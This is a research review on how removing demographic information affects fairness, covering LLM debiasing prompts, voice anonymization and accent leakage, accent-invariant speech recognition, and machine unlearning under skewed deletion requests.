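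Wang and colleagues tested ten models. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored between 0.95 and 1 on two popular fairness tests, but seldom above 0.75 on the new measures. The researchers then gave three of the larger models four debiasing instructions from earlier papers. One instruction tells the model to answer as if the question had not mentioned protected characteristics, which is roughly like deleting a column from a table. In nearly every case the instructions lowered difference awareness, more on questions of value than on questions of fact. A model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would now say neither sex was. The exception was a set of questions about which religious groups could seek asylum in the United States.

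Alignment as a whole did not have this effect. In the five models for which Wang and colleagues had a version from before instruction tuning, the tuned version scored higher on both measures. The fairness questions name the groups openly, so this result is consistent with *Aligned but Blind*, in which Sun and colleagues found that the aligned model recognized race when the prompt made it clear but lost awareness of it when the words were ambiguous.

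Debiasing instructions seem to suppress what a model knows about groups rather than erase it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suspect that a model asked to judge whether a difference matters and answer in one step falls back on the easier rule of treating everyone alike. They had models first decide whether group membership should matter in a situation, then answer accordingly. On the four sets about values, with ten models including GPT-5.6-Luna, this procedure produced the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and set. It beat the plain question, an instruction to remove bias, and a definition of the two principles in all but two combinations. Only a prompt with two worked examples from the same set was competitive with it.

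That count covers only difference awareness, which a model can raise by treating groups differently more often. Wang and colleagues had already found that prompts encouraging equity raised difference awareness and generally lowered contextual awareness. Zhang and colleagues also found that separating the steps did not always solve the problem. The model sometimes fell back on equal treatment while deciding whether the difference mattered, and giving it the correct decision did not always improve the final answer.

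### From test questions to users

The tests use tasks such as pairing "black" with "revolver" or labeling a list of janitors by race because they are easy to score, but very few people ask a chatbot to do such things. A stereotype that appears in the tests might also affect a reference letter or a screening of job applicants, but the tests can't show how often. Wang and colleagues caution that multiple-choice results don't necessarily predict how a model behaves in open-ended use, and advise using their scores to compare models rather than as absolute measures. Their scores also combine questions about race, gender, religion and other attributes, so an average can hide poor performance on one group's questions. Four of their eight question sets are specific to the United States.

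Dialect tests need the same text in two dialects to hold the meaning constant, so one version has to be a rewrite of the other. One of Yang's collections converts mainstream text into dialect by fixed rules, and another pairs real tweets with human rewritings in mainstream English. Neither captures how a particular person writes to a chatbot about a tax form or a sick child, including how much dialect she uses. Yang calls for collections written by native speakers and checked by their communities.

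Xu and colleagues expected a model that handles African American English poorly to push speakers of the dialect to switch to mainstream English. If they do, the logs of the company running the model will contain fewer failures, even though users are doing extra work to prevent them. People who stop using the product will leave no record. Measuring these effects would require following the same people over time and recording how they write, whether they get what they asked for and whether they come back.

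Most evidence on removing demographic attributes comes from models that few people use directly. Editing internal features requires access to a model's weights, so researchers have worked with GPT-2, Gemma-2 and Llama 3. Outsiders can test the newest commercial models with prompts, but they can't compare them with their pre-alignment versions. The companies that train these models have both versions and could test each with the same questions in both dialects.

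## Tests of removing accent and speaker identity from speech

A recording is harder to edit than a text because the same sounds carry both the words and the speaker's traits. For example, listeners tell "beat" from "bit" mainly by formants, the resonances of the speaker's mouth and throat. Formants also differ between accents, tend to be higher in women and children, who have shorter vocal tracts, and change when a cleft palate or surgery alters the mouth. Shifting the formants to disguise the speaker therefore also shifts the cue listeners use to identify the word.

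Researchers have tried removing accent and speaker identity at two points. Voice anonymization changes the recording before anyone else receives it. Accent-invariant training and the unlearning of individual speakers change the speech recognizer.

### How an anonymizer works

Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026) report on the third VoicePrivacy Challenge, a 2024 competition in which 13 teams submitted 36 anonymizers. Each had to hide who was speaking while keeping the words and the emotion. Most work in three steps:

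1. Separate the content from the speaker. One network, often taken from a speech recognizer, turns the recording into features that describe the speech sounds. Other components measure the pitch and summarize the voice as a list of numbers, the speaker embedding.
2. Replace the speaker. The program swaps the embedding for that of a "pseudo-speaker", which may be an average of many voices, a voice drawn at random from a pool, or an artificial voice. Some programs also distort the pitch.
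3. Resynthesize. A speech synthesizer produces a new recording from the content features, the pitch and the new voice.

Later studies often reuse three of the organizers' systems, which differ mainly in how they represent speech content. The phonetic system (B3 in the challenge) transcribes the recording into phonetic symbols and synthesizes speech from them. The quantizing system (B5) replaces each short slice of sound with the nearest entry in a fixed set. The codec system (B4) also reduces the content to discrete tokens, but uses a language model to generate the new voice from them.

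Changing the embedding changes the timbre of the voice, but an accent lies largely in pronunciation, which passes through the content features. The accent survives if these features preserve an unusual pronunciation, but replacing it with the nearest familiar sound removes the accent and may turn the word into a different one.

### Being understood and being protected

An anonymizer can fail a group of speakers by garbling their words or by leaving them easy to recognize. Word error rate measures the garbling. The usual measure of recognizability is the equal error rate of an attacker, a program that scores how similar an anonymized recording is to recordings of a known person and declares a match when the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but misses more true ones. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the false-match rate equals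 the missed-match rate. A higher figure means better protection, since the attacker is always right at 0% and does no better than chance at 50%.

Tayebi Arasteh, Arias-Vergara and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Speech Anonymization on Pathology and Its Limits*, use this error rate to estimate how many other people would match when an attacker looks for one person among 2,742 speakers. About 110 would match at the 4.0% rate they measured on the original recordings, and about 898 at the 32.8% rate they measured after anonymization.

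A surviving accent shrinks that crowd, and it shrinks it most for minorities. Suppose an attacker with a 30% error rate searches 1,000 people, which leaves about 300 false matches. If the person has an accent that only 30 of them share, and the accent is still audible, the attacker can ignore everyone else and is left with about nine. (This assumes that the attacker is as accurate among people with the same accent, which may be optimistic.)

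The equal error rate also depends on the attacker's skill. The challenge's attacker had a copy of the anonymizer and trained on its output. When a follow-up competition invited stronger attacks, four systems that had scored at least 40% dropped to the 20% category. The rate also comes from comparisons that use little speech. In *VoxTubeS*, Zhang, Lu and Yamagishi (2026) tested an anonymizer with an equal error rate of 26.8%. An attacker that combined 30 anonymized recordings of each person picked the right speaker out of 1,000 in 17.5% of attempts, compared with 0.1% by chance.

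### Thirteen accents become two

Bakari, Le Blouch and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Leakage Through Accent Cues in Voice Anonymisation*, ran 1,300 recordings through the organizers' systems. The recordings covered 13 English accents, with ten speakers for each. An automatic classifier then guessed the accent of every recording. The table gives the share it guessed correctly for seven of the accents and for all 13 together:

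| Accent | Original | Phonetic system | Codec system | Quantizing system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian | 76% | 67% | 53% | 56% |
| American | 20% | 32% | 46% | 24% |
| English | 78% | 4% | 62% | 0% |
| Scottish | 82% | 2% | 41% | 0% |
| South Asian | 88% | 0% | 21% | 0% |
| Filipino | 80% | 13% | 34% | 10% |
| Hong Kong | 44% | 2% | 16% | 0% |
| All 13 | 57% | 10% | 28% | 8% |

The classifier did no better than a random guess, one in 13, at identifying accents in the quantizing system's output. Bakari and colleagues treat this as the ideal, and note that an anonymizer can reach it either by giving everyone a random accent or by giving everyone the same one. Both hide a speaker's origin equally well, but if every voice comes out Canadian, Canadians keep their accent and the twelve other groups lose theirs. The results are much closer to this second case. Bakari and colleagues conclude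 that the phonetic and codec systems shift other accents toward American and Canadian speech, and attribute this to training data in which most speakers had American accents. The classifier recognized American speakers more often after anonymization than before.

They also interpret the high Canadian scores as weaker protection for Canadians, which is doubtful. If an anonymizer makes most people sound Canadian, a Canadian-sounding recording reveals little about who made it. Counting how often the classifier labeled other speakers "Canadian" would settle this. The codec system's 62% for English accents looks more like a real leak, since the system pushed other speakers toward North America, not England.

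Bakari and colleagues then modified the codec system so that the written text guided the resynthesis. This lowered the overall figure from 28% to 18%, although Filipino accents became slightly easier to identify (from 34% to 39%). They warn that suppressing accents more strongly may make speech sound less natural, and they call for measuring word error rate, which their experiment did not do.

### What happens to the words

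In *PHONOS*, Quamer, Tseng and colleagues (2026) ran 400 recordings by four speakers of Indian English through the content and synthesis steps of an anonymizer, then transcribed the results with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer. They did the same with American speech. Each speaker kept their own voice, so the test measures only the damage from taking speech apart and rebuilding it.

| Recording | Word error rate, American speech | Word error rate, Indian English |
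|---|---|---|
| Original | 5% | 11% |
| Resynthesized | 7% | 35% |
| Resynthesized, with pronunciation translated to American | not applicable | 24% |

Resynthesis raised the error rate by two points for American speakers and 24 points for Indian speakers, widening the gap between the groups from 6 points to 28. Quamer and colleagues attribute the difference to the content network, which had trained mainly on native English speech. Resynthesis also removed part of the Indian accent, even though the system had not been set to change it. A classifier labeled 13.5% of the original Indian recordings as one of its native accents, compared with 57.5% of the resynthesized ones. The network apparently replaced unfamiliar sounds with familiar ones, and some of the replacements were wrong.

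This is good evidence that an anonymizer can damage speech in one accent much more than speech in another, but it comes from four speakers, one accent and a small version of Whisper. A full anonymizer would also change the voice, which might add errors.

Measurements of this kind are scarce, and the larger evaluations leave the question open. In the VoicePrivacy Challenge, the word error rate was 1.85% on the original test recordings and between 3.2% and 4.8% for the six systems with the strongest protection. The increase is modest, but the recordings were clean readings of audiobooks, and Tomashenko and colleagues acknowledge that the recordings contain hardly any heavily accented speech. They also caution that word error rates do not always reflect how well people understand a recording. Zhang and colleagues tested anonymizers on English speech from YouTube and found that Whisper's transcripts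 of the anonymized speech differed from its transcripts of the originals by 26% to 31% of words, but they report only an average for all accents.

### Accent neutralization

The third row of the table comes from accent neutralization, which deliberately replaces a speaker's pronunciation with another accent's. Quamer and colleagues first had a synthesizer read the text of each Indian English training sentence in an American accent. They aligned this reading with the original speaker's timing and converted it to the speaker's voice, which approximates how that person would sound with an American accent. They then trained a second network to convert the Indian pronunciations into the American ones with a delay of about a quarter of a second, fast enough for live conversation.

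Resynthesis raised the word error rate by 24 points. Translation removed 11 of them, which left the rate more than twice that of the original recordings. The artificial training targets had a word error rate of 9%, slightly below the originals. That result is an upper limit on performance, because the synthesizer was given the correct text, which a live system has to work out from the sound.

Twenty listeners rated how foreign the recordings sounded on a nine-point scale. The average was 5.00 for the original Indian English, 4.89 after resynthesis alone and 4.14 after translation. They gave untouched American speech 3.90, so translation removed most of the difference they heard. Their rating of sound quality fell from 3.83 to 3.49 out of 5.

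Quamer and colleagues motivate neutralization partly by privacy and partly by prejudice. They cite research in which listeners judged non-native speakers to be less trustworthy and less competent, with effects on hiring and on credibility in court. A job applicant who expects such treatment may reasonably want the option. Lin and colleagues, in contrast, warn that speech technology built around a standard variety requires "acoustic assimilation" and treats other ways of speaking as mistakes to correct. The two positions conflict less if speakers decide when to use neutralization than if an employer turns it on for a whole call center. The experiment didn't test what speakers would choose, because it used existing recordings and collected ratings only from listeners. Quamer and colleagues note that no speech is free of accent and that American English was only their chosen target. For anyone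 who values sounding Indian, though, successful neutralization is representational erasure, even if the transcript is accurate.

### Which group is easiest to recognize

In the VoicePrivacy Challenge, the attacker's equal error rate on the original recordings was 8.8% for women and 0.4% for men, so men were easier to recognize. An anonymizer from Nankai University raised the rate to 34% for women and 20% for men, which still left men less protected. One from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology raised it to 24% for women and 37% for men, which left women less protected. Five systems kept the difference below half a percentage point, so anonymization can protect men and women about equally.

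Tomashenko and colleagues also report the gap relative to the average of the two rates. By that measure, the original recordings are the least fair, with a gap of 182%. The Nankai system reduces this relative gap to about 52%, but widens the gap in percentage points from 8.4 to 14. Anonymization raises both rates, so it can shrink the relative gap even when the absolute gap grows. With only 40 speakers in the test, either figure could also depend on a few people who are unusually easy or hard to recognize.

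The people in the test matter as much as the measure. Dufour, Magron and Rouvier (2026), in *VoxAnon*, built a test set of celebrity interviews with nearly equal numbers of speakers by gender, age, accent and pitch. They compared it with a version in which they had halved one group for each attribute, including men and Indian-accented speakers. Across 16 combinations of attacker and anonymizer (some using the original speech), they recorded which group was easiest and which was hardest to re-identify:

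- Indian-accented speakers were rarely at either extreme in the balanced test. When Dufour and colleagues halved their number, they became the easiest accent group to re-identify in 56% of combinations, and in 69% if the attacker had trained on balanced data.
- Men were the easiest to re-identify in 75% of combinations when the attacker's training data was unbalanced but the test was balanced. In the unbalanced test, they became the hardest in 69%.

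Dufour and colleagues conclude that a fair evaluation needs balanced training and test data. That is right for comparing anonymizers. But real sets of recordings are seldom balanced, and a speaker with a rare accent may be easier to identify because few others sound similar. The result from unbalanced data may be closer to the risk that speaker faces.

Some differences remained when all the data were balanced. The table gives the equal error rate by accent, averaged over the four attackers that Dufour and colleagues used:

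| Accent | Original | Phonetic system | Codec system | Quantizing system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 1.7% | 25.1% | 15.3% | 27.4% |
| English | 2.7% | 32.1% | 25.9% | 31.7% |
| Indian | 1.5% | 28.6% | 19.4% | 28.3% |
| Australian | 1.3% | 27.2% | 23.0% | 32.1% |

American speakers were the easiest to re-identify in 10 of the 12 combinations of attacker and anonymizer. One possible reason is that systems trained mostly on American speech preserve the pronunciation habits that distinguish one American from another but blur those of other speakers. If so, the flaw that garbles an Indian speaker's words also helps to hide who is speaking, and an audit that measured only protection against re-identification would rank the worse-served group as better off. This explanation is a conjecture from two studies that used different systems, and each accent group in VoxAnon had only 12 or 13 test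 speakers.

A system can also score well on fairness while working poorly for everyone. Zhang and colleagues trained speaker-verification programs, like those a bank might use to confirm a caller's identity, on anonymized speech. The program trained on speech from the harshest anonymizer had a gender fairness score of 0.998 out of 1, compared with 0.945 for the program trained on the original recordings. But its equal error rate, which should be low for this use, was about 45% for both women and men, compared with 7% for women and 4% for men with the original recordings.

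### People with speech disorders

Hospitals want to share recordings of patients so that researchers can train programs to detect speech disorders, but the recordings identify the patients. Anonymizing the recordings could remove the signs of illness along with the patients' identity. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tested this on recordings of 2,742 German speakers, including healthy adults and children for comparison. The patients had one of four conditions: dysarthria (poor control of the speech muscles), dysglossia (changes to the mouth or tongue, for example from oral cancer), dysphonia (a disorder of the voice) or a cleft lip and palate.

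Their main method needs no trained model. It breaks each short slice of sound into resonances, each with an angle φ proportional to its frequency, and replaces φ with φ^α. They drew α at random between 0.75 and 0.90. At 16,000 samples per second, α = 0.8 moves a resonance at 500 Hz to about 690 Hz. Frequencies below roughly 2,500 Hz rise and higher ones fall, so the voice sounds like someone else's.

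Anonymization equalized protection between age groups. The equal error rate rose from 1.3% to 32.3% for adults and from 6.2% to 32.1% for children. However, the attacker had learned only from ordinary speech. When the researchers trained one on anonymized speech as well, the protection largely collapsed, as the fourth column shows:

| Condition | Attacker's error rate, original | After anonymization | After anonymization, better-informed attacker | Patients the detector missed, before → after |
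|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dysarthria | 1.8% | 36.6% | 7.1% | 5.9% → 10.8% |
| Dysglossia | 1.8% | 34.3% | 8.7% | 7.4% → 4.9% |
| Dysphonia | 2.2% | 38.9% | 10.5% | 2.9% → 5.5% |
| Cleft lip and palate | 7.0% | 32.2% | 12.0% | 9.8% → 9.2% |

Against this attacker, the rate was 8.3% for healthy adults and 14.9% for healthy children, so adults were again easier to recognize. The rates had converged at 32% only because the other attacker was weaker.

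The last column shows how often a detection program, retrained on the anonymized recordings, missed people who had the condition. Misses nearly doubled for dysarthria but fell for dysglossia. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues suggest the fall may be because dysglossia mainly affects how people form vowels and consonants, which the method may disturb less. The effects by sex were mostly small. The largest loss was for dysarthria in men, where the detector's AUC fell from 96.8% to 92.8%, compared with 99.0% to 97.8% in women. For dysphonia, the detector performed better for men before anonymization and for women afterward, but the data included only eight women with the condition.

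The researchers also passed the recordings through a neural synthesizer without trying to disguise the speakers. The AUC for detecting cleft lip and palate, the only condition they studied in children, fell from 96.4% to 90.5%, while the AUC for the other three conditions changed by less than one point. The synthesizer had been trained on healthy English speakers, so this resembles the case of Indian English, in that resynthesis does the most harm to the voices least like the training data.

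People notice anonymization even when programs still perform well on the altered speech. In *Perceptual implications of automatic anonymization in pathological speech* (Tayebi Arasteh, Afza and colleagues, 2025), ten listeners heard original and anonymized recordings of 180 of these German speakers. They identified the anonymized version 91% of the time and rated its quality at 49 out of 100, compared with 79 for the original. The drop ranged from 23 points for speakers with dysphonia to 36 for healthy adults, and the researchers detected no bias by the speaker's sex or age. A senior specialist rated the severity of each patient's disorder without knowing which recordings had been anonymized, and gave nearly the same ratings to both versions for dysarthria, dysglossia and dysphonia. This is encouraging for clinical use, though it rests on one specialist's judgment.

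### Training a recognizer to ignore accent

Accent-invariant training leaves the recording alone and tries to make the recognizer's internal features the same for all accents. It uses an adversary, as Zhao and Gordon did with census data. *Adversarial Learning of Raw Speech Features for Domain Invariant Speech Recognition* (2018) describes a common version, in which three networks train together:

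1. A feature extractor turns the sound into features.
2. A speech classifier uses the features to identify the speech sounds, learning from recordings that have transcripts.
3. An accent classifier uses the same features to guess the accent, for which it needs only recordings with known accents, not transcripts.

The feature extractor tries to minimize

(error of the speech classifier) − λ × (error of the accent classifier),

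where λ sets how strongly the training penalizes traces of accent. The minus sign rewards the extractor for making the accent classifier fail. In practice, the program computes the correction that would help the accent classifier and reverses its sign before applying it to the extractor, a technique called gradient reversal. The finished recognizer doesn't use the accent classifier.

The researchers tested this with American and British recordings, supposing that transcripts existed for only one of the two accents:

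| Training data | Word error rate, American speakers | Word error rate, British speakers |
|---|---|---|
| American with transcripts | 11.5% | 28.1% |
| The same, plus British without transcripts and an adversary | 16.5% | 23.1% |
| Both with transcripts, no adversary | 10.9% | 15.0% |

The adversary lowered the error rate for British speakers by five points and raised it for American speakers by five, which narrowed the gap from 16.6 points to 6.6 without reducing total errors. Transcribing the British recordings narrowed the gap further, to 4.1 points, and worked better for both groups. In the reverse test, with transcripts for British speech only, the adversary lowered the error rate for American speakers just slightly, from 23.4% to 23.2%, and raised it for British speakers from 18.4% to 19.6%. The trade-off was better in a similar test with men's and women's voices. When only the men's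 recordings had transcripts, the adversary cut the error rate on speech sounds from 37.2% to 32.3% for women and raised it from 24.6% to 25.4% for men.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *AIPNet*, used about four million recordings in nine accents. They first trained the feature extractor to hide the accent, without using transcripts, and then trained the whole recognizer to transcribe. When only the American recordings had transcripts, adding the first stage lowered the word error rate from 31.8% to 29.8% for the other eight accents and from 10.6% to 9.4% for American speech.

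Chen and colleagues then generated automatic transcripts for the other accents and trained the recognizer on them with the adversary still running. This gave the lowest error rate for the eight accents, 25.9%, compared with 27.8% for an ordinary model trained on the same transcripts. The error rate fell from 36.1% to 32.6% for Indian English but rose slightly for Canadian English. For American speech it was 11.8%, compared with 9.4% to 9.7% for the alternatives. Judging the result requires weighing a loss of about two points for the best-served group against a similar gain for speakers whose error rates were almost three times as high.

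With human transcripts for all nine accents, keeping the adversary during the second stage raised the error rate for every accent, from 5.7% to 6.2% for American speech and from 9.0% to 10.5% for the others. Chen and colleagues suggest that the adversary helps by preventing overfitting when good transcripts are scarce, but interferes with training when they are plentiful. This fits the exception that Jones and colleagues allowed, in which removal steers a model with too little training data away from noise. Both accent experiments are several years old and used much smaller recognizers than today's, so the effects may differ in size today. In Chen and colleagues' data, though, removing accent from the features lowered the error rate for non-American speakers by about two percentage points, while training on human transcripts of their speech lowered it from 27.8% to 9.0%.

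## Simulated deletion requests

Accent-invariant training hides a trait that many speakers share, whereas a deletion request concerns the recordings of one person, who may keep using the product. Researchers simulate these requests to study their consequences. They choose which recordings to delete (the forget set), apply an unlearning method, and compare the result with a model trained from scratch on the remaining recordings (the retain set).

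*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) sets a strict standard for this comparison. Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data produce different models. An unlearning method succeeds if it produces each possible model with the same probability as training without the forget set would. The standard covers only the influence of the deleted records, so if training without them makes a model work worse for a group, perfect unlearning causes the same decline.

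### Retraining, sharding and gradient ascent

Retraining from scratch on the retain set meets the standard by definition, but every request then takes as much computation as the original training. Bourtoule and colleagues reduce the computation by splitting the data into shards, training one model on each, and combining the models' answers by vote. Deleting a record then means retraining only the model whose shard contained it. They also divide each shard into slices, add the slices one at a time during training, and save a copy of the model before adding each one, so retraining can restart from the last copy that predates the record.

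With 20 shards of 50 slices each, this method handled eight deletions from a set of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and accuracy fell by less than two points. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labeled photographs, it was only 1.36 times as fast, and the share of photographs whose correct label was among the model's top five guesses fell by 19 points. This loss was much smaller when the researchers started from a model already trained on public images. They attribute the loss to having too few examples of each class in each shard. Small groups face the same problem, since 200 records spread over 20 shards leave only ten in each.

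A company saves more time if it puts the people most likely to request deletion in the same few shards. Bourtoule and colleagues warn that models may be biased against these people, and that grouping them could make predictions less fair. A possible reason is that if all of a group's records are in 2 of the 20 shards, the 18 models that never trained on that group can outvote the two that did.

Gradient ascent changes the existing model instead. Ordinary training repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters in the direction that reduces its loss, a measure of error. Gradient ascent moves them in the opposite direction for the forget set, usually while continuing ordinary training on the retain set. Aylapuram, Elluru and Agarwal (2025), in *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning*, write the update as

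θ ← θ + η × gradient of [L(forget set) − α × L(retain set)],

where θ stands for the parameters, L is the loss, η sets the size of the step and α the weight of the retained data. The usual loss has no upper limit. A model that had never trained on the forget set would still do reasonably well on it, but gradient ascent goes past that point unless the developer stops it.

### Five speakers out of 100

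The speech recognizer described at the start, which could no longer transcribe the people it had forgotten, came from an experiment of this kind. Ok and colleagues trained the recognizer on recordings of 100 English speakers reading aloud, then tried to make it forget five of them. They tested it on new recordings of those five and of the other 95, and on eight people who were not in the training data.

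They also tested privacy. An attacker, a simple linear classifier, used the recognizer's internal features to predict whether a speaker had been in the training data. The target was the attacker's score against the retrained model rather than the lowest possible score, because the retrained model had never trained on the five speakers.

| Model | Word error rate, 95 retained speakers | Word error rate, 5 forgotten speakers | Word error rate, 8 unseen speakers | Attacker's score, forgotten speakers |
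|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.75% | 8.90% | 7.69% | 60.1 |
| Retrained without the five | 7.43% | 11.05% | 7.06% | 52.7 |
| More training on the 95 only | 6.64% | 8.58% | 6.36% | 60.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 6.91% | 99.61% | 6.57% | 64.4 |
| SCRUB | 6.79% | 99.56% | 6.33% | 43.0 |
| Random labels | 6.91% | 7.60% | 6.64% | 47.6 |
| Method aimed at speaker features | 7.60% | 9.55% | 7.30% | 52.6 |

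Retraining without the forgotten speakers' recordings raised their error rate by about two points. Gradient ascent raised it by 91 points, while transcripts for everyone else improved. SCRUB, which trains a model to match the original model's outputs on the retain set and differ from them on the forget set, did the same damage.

Gradient ascent also failed to protect the five speakers' privacy. The attacker's score rose from 60.1 to 64.4, meaning it became easier to tell that the speakers had been in the training data. One plausible reason is that a recognizer that fails on only a few voices processes them differently from all others.

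Ok and colleagues attached a small speaker classifier to the sixth layer of the recognizer, and every method tried to disrupt what this classifier could learn about the five voices. Words and voice share the same features, as they do in anonymization, so disrupting the voice information without limit also destroyed word recognition, though none of the methods aimed to do this.

The method from Ok and colleagues uses a more limited push. It trains the speaker classifier while the rest of the network stays fixed, finds the central point of each forgotten speaker's recordings, and then trains the whole network to move the recordings away from that point. The penalty depends on the angle between a recording and the central point, so it is bounded. Meanwhile, the recognizer keeps learning to transcribe the retained speakers. The researchers chose the sixth layer because an attacker using that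 layer was right about the five speakers 75% of the time in the original model but only 52% of the time in the retrained one.

The word error rate of 9.55% and an attacker's score almost equal to the retrained model's show that a recognizer can forget a person's data and still work for that person. Recognizers transcribe strangers every day, so a forgotten speaker can reasonably expect to be transcribed as well as a stranger.

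The smaller differences in the table mean little. Removing five speakers lowered the error rate for unseen speakers from 7.69% to 7.06%, which is probably noise, since less training data shouldn't help. The 9.55% doesn't show that the new method works better for forgotten speakers than retraining does, because the method included extra training on the retained speakers, which by itself lowered the error rate for everyone. The privacy result depends on a linear attacker, and a stronger one might find more. The experiment involved one choice of five speakers, and Ok and colleagues balanced gender and accent between the forgotten and retained speakers, so it can't show what happens when the people who leave share an accent.

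### When failure is the goal

Like the researchers who kept opted-out speakers' words out of meeting transcripts, Shamsian, Shaar and colleagues (2025), in *Go Beyond Your Means*, want the recognizer to fail for a chosen speaker. They apply gradient ascent to Whisper-Tiny, but before each step they remove every component of the update that would affect any of a small batch of retained recordings, so that the change should harm only the target.

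Averaged over five speakers, the error rate on new recordings of the target speaker rose from 10.1% to 98.5%, while the error rate on the general test set rose from 11.1% to 14.0%. An earlier method raised the target's error rate to 94.8% but also raised the general error rate to 32.5%. The general error rate is an average over the test speakers, so the increase could be larger for people who sound like the target. *EMMA* found that some methods for erasing celebrities from an image generator also damaged similar faces.

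The two aims suit different people. Someone who doesn't want strangers' devices to transcribe her may want the recognizer to fail, but a patient who withdraws recordings from a hospital's dataset and still dictates messages on her phone wants it to work. A form worded only as "delete my voice data" does not distinguish between them. Deletion ordinarily means training without the data, and the table above shows that the resulting recognizer still works.

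### Why 50 deletions can matter more to a small group

In the speaker experiment, the damage came from poor approximations to retraining. Accurate deletion can also do damage when many requests come from one group.

Suppose a model trains on 5,000 records from group A and 200 from group B, and 50 people request deletion. If they are a random sample, about 48 of them belong to A and 2 to B. If all 50 belong to one group, that group would lose 1% of its records if it is A and 25% if it is B.

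We can estimate the effect by assuming that the part of a group's error rate caused by too little data is 1/√n, where n is the number of records in the group. The error in many statistical estimates shrinks at about this rate, though the exact scale here is invented.

| | Records before | Error from limited data | Records after 50 deletions | Error from limited data | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
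| Group A | 5,000 | 1.41% | 4,950 | 1.42% | 0.007 points |
| Group B | 200 | 7.07% | 150 | 8.16% | 1.09 points |

The same 50 deletions raise group B's error rate about 150 times as much as group A's. If the two groups use the model in proportion to their original records, B's extra errors raise the overall error rate by only 0.04 points. Even if 1% of each group requested deletion, B's error rate would rise five times as much as A's. The formula assumes that the model learns about each group only from that group's records. Where the groups are alike, the model also learns about B from A's records, so B's error rate should rise less than the formula predicts.

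### Skewed requests in image models

De Min, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Group-robust Machine Unlearning*, tested skewed deletion requests on three image datasets. In each, they deleted half of one group's training images and retrained the model. They defined groups by an attribute and the correct answer together. In FairFace, for example, where the model predicts a person's age from a photograph, the group was African Americans aged 20 to 29.

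Their remedy is reweighting. During retraining, each remaining image of a group counts α times, where

α = (images of the group before deletion) / (images of the group after deletion).

In the example above, each of group B's 150 remaining records would count as 1.33 records, so the group would have the same influence on training as before.

| Collection and group | Group's accuracy, original | Retrained | Retrained with reweighting | Overall accuracy, original → retrained |
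|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, blond men | 40.6% | 34.4% | 41.3% | 95.9% → 95.9% |
| FairFace, African Americans aged 20–29 | 71.2% | 58.7% | 69.6% | 57.2% → 56.5% |
| Waterbirds, water birds shown on land | 56.6% | 49.4% | 51.6% | 87.7% → 86.5% |

Accuracy on the group whose data was deleted fell by 6 to 13 points, while overall accuracy fell by about one point at most. The drop was larger for smaller groups. In CelebA, blond men make up 0.8% of the training images. When De Min and colleagues deleted enough of these images to reduce that share to 0.1%, accuracy on the group fell by about 20 points. Cutting the largest group, women who aren't blond, from 44% of the images to 7% had only a mild effect.

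Some of this damage may come from a change in the dataset's age distribution rather than a loss of skill at recognizing faces. Deleting half of the African Americans in their twenties makes that age group a smaller share of the African Americans in the dataset. A model trained on it will probably answer "20–29" less often for African American faces, even when that answer is right, and it could become more accurate for African Americans of other ages. The departure from equalized odds rose from 5.4 to 9.2 after plain retraining and returned to 5.6 with reweighting.

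Reweighting recovered all of the loss in CelebA and most of it in FairFace, but less than a third in Waterbirds, the smallest dataset. De Min and colleagues suggest that the model overfits when it sees the same few images more often. Reweighting restores a group's influence but not the information in its deleted records, so it works worst for groups with little data.

The results were more mixed for methods that avoid full retraining. On FairFace, reweighting raised the group's accuracy after SCRUB from 61.3% to 70.2%, but lowered it from 69.4% to 67.0% for a method that fine-tunes the model while shrinking its parameters. De Min and colleagues' own method, which weakens the statistical link between the forgotten images' features and their group, reached 66.1% without reweighting and 70.3% with it.

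Reweighting requires the developer to know every person's group, so a company that has deleted race from its records can't use it to protect a racial group. It also only restores the original model's performance, so the model is still wrong about blond men in CelebA more than half the time.

### Census, credit and court records

Results on tabular data look more reassuring. In *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023) deleted half of either the advantaged or the disadvantaged group from data on income, bank marketing and recidivism. Retraining on the remaining data changed the fairness measures only slightly.

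The way they chose the forget set probably explains part of this. They deleted women regardless of income, for instance, which leaves the share of high earners among women about the same. De Min and colleagues instead deleted people with one particular answer, which changes the link between group and answer. The tables were also fairly large, with about 45,000 records or more in two of the three. Overall accuracy changed by less than 5%, but that doesn't show how accurate the model was for each group.

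In the same experiment, sharded retraining with likely requesters grouped together was fairest in nine of ten comparisons, as measured by the ratio between the two groups' rates of favorable decisions. This seems to contradict the warning from Bourtoule and colleagues, but both can be right. If most of the voting models never trained on a group, their vote could bring that ratio closer to one while making more mistakes about the group's members.

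Deletion is harder when the developer has trained the model with a fairness penalty. Oesterling, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Machine Unlearning*, work with a penalty that compares people in pairs, one from each group:

penalty = [average over all pairs of (score of the person in A − score of the person in B), counting zero for pairs whose true outcomes differ]².

The fairness penalty is zero when the two groups' scores balance out over pairs with the same true outcome. Each person in one group is paired with every person in the other, so a single deletion changes many terms at once. Most fast unlearning methods don't work here because they assume that each record contributes separately to the loss. Oesterling and colleagues derive a one-step correction to the parameters that accounts for the missing pairs, and add random noise to the training objective to mask the small error that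 remains.

They prove two guarantees. For any set of possible models,

P(unlearning gives a model in the set) ≤ e^ε × P(retraining gives a model in the set) + δ,

and the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged. The smaller ε and δ are, the harder it is to tell the unlearned model from a retrained one. The difference in error rates between the groups, averaged over true-positive and false-positive rates, also can't exceed the retrained model's by more than an amount that shrinks toward zero as the dataset grows. Both guarantees use the retrained model as the yardstick. If retraining without half of a minority widens the gap, the guarantees allow unlearning to widen it as much.

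The experiments used logistic regression on recidivism, census and high-school survey data, with race as the attribute. Up to 20% of the records were deleted at random or from the majority, and up to 10% from the minority. The corrected model stayed close to one retrained with the penalty, and it usually had a smaller gap than models trained without the penalty.

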